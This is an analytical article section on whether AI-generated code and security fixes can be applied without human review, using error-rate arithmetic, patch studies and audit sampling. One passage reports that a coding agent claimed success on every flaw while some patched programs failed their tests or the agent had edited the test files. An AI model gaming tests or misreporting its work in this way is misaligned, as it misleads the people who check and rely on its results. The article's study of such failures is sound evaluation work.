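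## Repair without human review

Combining checks lowers the share of accepted fixes that are wrong, but some wrong fixes still get through. When ordinary coding agents patched security flaws in tests, experts rejected roughly 20% to 45% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Whether a repair loop should apply fixes without human review depends on how much harm the wrong ones do and whether a reviewer would catch them. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and some wrong fixes do so little harm that reading every patch isn't worth the time.

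### How low the error rate has to be

Let d be the false discovery rate, B the benefit of a correct fix and H the harm from a wrong one, both in the same unit, such as hours of work. Applying every accepted fix does more good than harm if

(1 − d)B > dH, or equivalently d < B / (B + H)

If a wrong fix does as much harm as a correct one does good, d can be as high as 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the limit is 20%, and if it does 99 times as much, the limit is 1%. Staying below the limit shows only that applying the fixes is better than discarding them, and having a person read them first might be better still.

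The value of d has to be measured on the pipeline's own fixes, because it varies with the bugs, the model and the number of attempts. The agent's reports of success can't replace that measurement. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), Claude Code reported success on every flaw, but when the researchers ran the full test suites themselves, they found three cases where the patched program failed its tests or the agent had changed the test files.

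### Security patches that passed every automatic check

*SoK* (2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge final, covers 63 flaws added to real open-source programs for the contest. The researchers also ran two simpler agents on the same flaws in the laboratory. The study provides some of the best evidence because two experts judged whether each patch was right after it had passed the usual automatic checks.

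Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, and the experts found 20 of those patches wrong (37.7%). For MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent, 26 of 57 passing patches were wrong (45.6%). For two of the more accurate contest systems, the shares were 16% and 21%. Shen and colleagues, who built PatchBench, report a range of 16% to 38%, which runs from the better of those two systems to Claude Code.

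The contest figures varied much more widely. One finalist had no wrong patches, though the study attributes this partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. Two others had accuracies of only 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two flaws.

Atlantis's 16% error rate also depends on which patches are counted. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that patches for 42 flaws passed the developers' own tests and that the organizers gave credit for 31, which makes 26% wrong. The 16% figure probably leaves out five patches that had failed some other check, since an accuracy of 84% corresponds to 31 out of 37.

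Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash but broke something the tests didn't cover. One made an image program produce the wrong colors along edges. Another made a program that unpacks archives rewrite relative links as absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they led.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, the group behind Atlantis, tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws, using the versions available in February 2026. Each combination had up to three attempts per flaw and saw the error output after a failure. The best combinations patched about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for the older Claude Code. About 20% of the best combinations' passing patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest.

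The team found 145 wrong patches. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was changing the program's normal behavior, for example by correctly checking for a missing value but then returning early and skipping the rest of the function. In 38, the agent treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the real mistake was a miscalculated length.

Manual review took so much work that each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. The contest's flaws were also not especially difficult. On PatchBench's harder flaws, about 40% of the patches that stopped the exploit failed full validation, even for the best agent.

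### The dispute over 1Password's study

The most prominent argument about unreviewed repair began on August 6, 2026, when the password-manager company 1Password published a study from its new security laboratory. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 patch six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

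All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, and each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths. Hoodlet said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team chose recent flaws so that memorized fixes would not inflate the results.

The researchers wrote nine prompts for each flaw. Some described the cause or the right fix correctly, and others were wrong about it. Each model tried every prompt 20 times in each of three settings: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the agent seemed to have looked up the official fix. Both models then graded each remaining patch, and the researchers averaged the two sets of grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel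 vulnerabilities* (2026), a blog post that the company revised in October, gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
| --- | --- |
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behavior | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be in the first row. They concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behavior, add flaws or hide existing ones than to fix known flaws.

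In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a critical review. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), its main points were that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and that the models used their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the flaw. This count, too, left out cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix.

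Both companies had a stake in the result. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's partnership with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source projects, and the 1Password paper uses two patches from that program as examples of what goes wrong. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, says that all three of the paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also once worked there, criticizes the paper for claiming there was very little earlier research and for calling comments from three industry colleagues "peer review".

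The objection about misleading prompts is fair, but those prompts explain only part of the low score. According to 1Password's revised post, the share of clean fixes was 15% with wrong guidance and only 31% when all the guidance was correct. The 31% is in some doubt because flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile review of the post's August version, gives 65.0% for correct guidance. Both sources give 15% for wrong guidance.

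### Why 26% and 86% can both be right

Trail of Bits counted patches that pass a check, while 1Password tried to count patches that are correct. A patch can pass the check without being correct, as happened with the flaw in Spring AI. The program passed users' text to a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the text. That blocks the supplied exploit, so the patch counts toward the 86%. But the dangerous component is still in use, and a different input may reach it. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

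Wheeler reports that Trail of Bits itself called the 86% far too generous as a measure of repair. If the 86% held for all of 1Password's patches, and every clean fix blocked the exploit, then 70% of the patches that blocked it were wrong in some way (1 − 26/86). The share falls to 46% if changes to other behavior don't count as errors. These numbers are rough because Trail of Bits' figure covers only about half as many patches as 1Password's. They are high even for exploit replay, which had false discovery rates of about a third to a half in other studies, but 1Password chose complex flaws and gave some of the agents bad advice.

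The study's weakest part is its grading. According to flyingpenguin, the paper says the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the maintainers' fixes as correct, but the fix for the kernel flaw contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in the next commit. The researchers later found the same error in 248 of the models' patches; the graders had caught it in 24 of them. In Chrome, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design had only moved the flaw to another part of the program, and the graders passed many of these.

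The known mistakes mostly made the patches look better than they were. Counting the 224 missed kernel errors would raise the share of patches that introduced a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders may also have rejected good patches, but these figures don't show how often.

The study has 6,080 patches but only six flaws, and 1Password says that results varied widely from flaw to flaw. Another thousand patches for the same six flaws would add almost no evidence about a seventh. The 26% is best read as an average over these flaws and this mix of prompts, and it could easily have been much higher or lower with different flaws or prompts.

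The study doesn't establish net harm either. Of the 53.9% in the worst group, all but 4.5 percentage points were patches that left the old flaw open without adding a new one. Such a patch does little damage unless the team closes the report and stops looking for the flaw, which is quite likely when nobody reviews the patch. The study counted outcomes without measuring the harm from each, and it didn't include a comparison with human programmers. On the two projects where flyingpenguin could check a human fix, the first human fix was faulty. Two cases are weak evidence, but when Shen and colleagues audited official fixes for PatchBench, they also found some that did not remove the root cause.

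1Password and its critics agree that blocking one exploit isn't enough. In a reply included in 1Password's post, Anthropic argues that writing patches has become faster than verifying them. It recommends checking patches by running them as well as reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. 1Password has since accepted that its constraints may have held the agents back, and says the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. In his guide for OpenSSF, Wheeler advises against presuming that a model can correctly fix every flaw, but says models can be especially good at flaws whose fix is confined to one or a few neighboring lines.

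### Which patches maintainers would merge

Outside security, the closest thing to a test of unreviewed repair is a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches written by five models for SWE-bench Verified issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main results, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR did not tell them which a model had written.

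The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had merged them all years before. METR therefore divided each model's score by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' lower scores from 35 to 24 percentage points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

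The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but also because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An unattended loop could apply an ugly patch that works and do no immediate harm, though someone will have to maintain the result. The false discovery rate, which counts only wrong fixes, is therefore lower than one half. For comparison, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 20% of accepted patches from newer systems on the same benchmark.

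The adjustment is rough too, because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had just one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch. METR says better prompting might solve many of the problems.

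### Errors and costs of human review

Human review also produces false positives and false negatives. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Changed standards and missing test results may explain some of these rejections, but if a repair loop sends every fix to one reviewer, that reviewer is likely to reject some good ones.

It is harder to say how often reviewers let a wrong fix through. None of these studies ran the best test, which would be to plant known defects in model-written patches and count how many of them reviewers find. The P2Patch study by Iranmanesh and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Its two reviewers rejected only 1 of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5, yet on average the final patches let through about 15% of the exploits that the official fixes block. If these were the same patches, the reviewers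 must have approved quite a few that were still exploitable, though they may have been looking mainly for broken features.

Expert involvement doesn't guarantee a good patch either. Dozens of Trail of Bits engineers worked on Patch the Planet, but Mierczuk and colleagues say they found problems in two of its patches. The kernel maintainers' off-by-one error also passed human review, although a person wrote that code.

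Suppose 200 of 1,000 accepted fixes are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. That leaves 720 good fixes and 60 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the remaining fixes are wrong. To lower that to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch more than 96% of the wrong fixes. Review works much better after strong tests than in place of them.

Review is also slow. In the laboratory tests for *SoK*, Claude Code's attempts cost a total of $119.53 in model fees, but judging the patches took a person-week. In 1Password's study, one attempt at a patch cost between two and three dollars, including automatic validation. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer of a complex security patch may need to understand the code about as well as someone who could write the fix. If so, reading several bad patches could take longer than writing one good patch by hand.

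Whether review is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. Let c be the share of wrong fixes that the reviewer catches, r the share of good fixes that the reviewer rejects, and C the cost of reading one fix. Review pays if

dcH > C + (1 − d)rB

Suppose the same reviewer (c = 0.7, r = 0.1) spends half an hour on each review, and a correct fix is worth two hours of work. If 20% of the fixes are wrong, review is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong fix exceeds about 5 hours of work. If only 5% are wrong, the threshold is about 20 hours.

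### Auditing a sample of accepted fixes

A team doesn't have to read every fix to find out how often its loop is wrong. It can draw a random sample of the accepted fixes and examine those carefully. If the true false discovery rate is d, the chance that n randomly chosen fixes are all correct is

(1 − d)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of d at which this chance, (1 − d)^n, falls to 5%. For small d, the chance is close to e^(−dn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

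| Audits, all correct | The false discovery rate is probably below |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty correct fixes in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 audited fixes with none wrong. If one of the 300 is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and if two are wrong, to about 2.1%.

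The calculation is easy, but several things can spoil the audit:

- The sample has to be random. Fixes that someone chose to look at, or that users complained about, will give a different rate.
- Each fix should be for a different bug. Fifty patches for each of six flaws are not 300 independent cases, which is the problem with generalizing from 1Password's study.
- The team should choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps auditing until it happens to get a long run of correct fixes, the bound no longer holds.
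- A new model, prompt or test suite can change the rate, so the old audits may no longer apply.

Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only a share c of the wrong fixes, an audit of n fixes that finds no errors shows that d is below about 3/(cn). With c = 0.5, the team needs to audit 600 fixes and find no errors to claim that d is below 1%. It can estimate c by adding fixes it knows are wrong to the sample without telling the auditors which ones they are.

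A larger test suite can still mislabel patches, so it doesn't replace a full audit. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the researchers labeled 90 patches for the web framework Django using the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS*, then reviewed the labels with help from language models and changed 11 of them. Eight patches that the tests had rejected were correct, and in most of these cases the failing test checked a detail that the issue never mentioned. Three of the 30 patches that had passed every test were wrong, and for each of them the researchers had an input that the official fix handles and the patch does not. It helps to ask auditors to look for such an input, because anyone can then run it and confirm the error.

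A small team may not be able to show that fewer than 1% of its accepted fixes are wrong. If it accepts 20 fixes a month, collecting the 300 it needs takes 15 months, and it will probably have changed models by then. If it audits 30 fixes and finds none wrong, it can claim a rate below 10%, which is enough when the harm from a wrong fix is at most about nine times the benefit of a correct one.

### When to accept a fix automatically

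There is no experiment that compares teams with and without human review, so any list of conditions has to mix evidence with judgment.

| Condition | Favors | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone other than the model wrote tests that contain the right answers | Automatic acceptance | Evidence: such tests rejected a third to a half of the security patches that had stopped an exploit |
| The fix is confined to a few lines and follows a well-known pattern | Automatic acceptance | Some evidence: in the AI Cyber Challenge, ordinary agents mostly succeeded on flaws of this kind |
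| The change is easy to undo, and a failure would show quickly | Automatic acceptance | Judgment |
| A wrong fix costs less than the review would | Automatic acceptance | Arithmetic, but with estimated costs |
| The repair involves several files, or the cause is far from the crash | A person | Evidence, mostly from security flaws |
| The bug report is vague or may be wrong | A person | Evidence: wrong guidance sharply lowered the share of clean fixes |
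| The agent changed the tests, or needed many attempts | A person | Evidence for both, and the loop can flag them automatically |
| The fix decides who may see or change something | A person | Judgment |

The last row follows from the hospital example by Saxe, since no check can enforce an access rule that nobody has written down.

A team can undo a bad change only if someone notices it. The shop could reverse the zero fix in a minute, but the page doesn't crash, so products might show zero stars for months before anyone complained. If a security patch is faulty, the team can restore the old code but can't recover stolen data.

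A team can start cautiously by having people review every fix for a while and record which ones were wrong, how many attempts each took and what kind of bug it was for. Those records can serve as the first audit. The team can then let the loop apply fixes on its own for the kinds of bug with the best record, and keep auditing a random sample of them. If the share of wrong fixes for one kind of bug rises above the limit the team set at the start, people go back to reviewing every fix for that kind.
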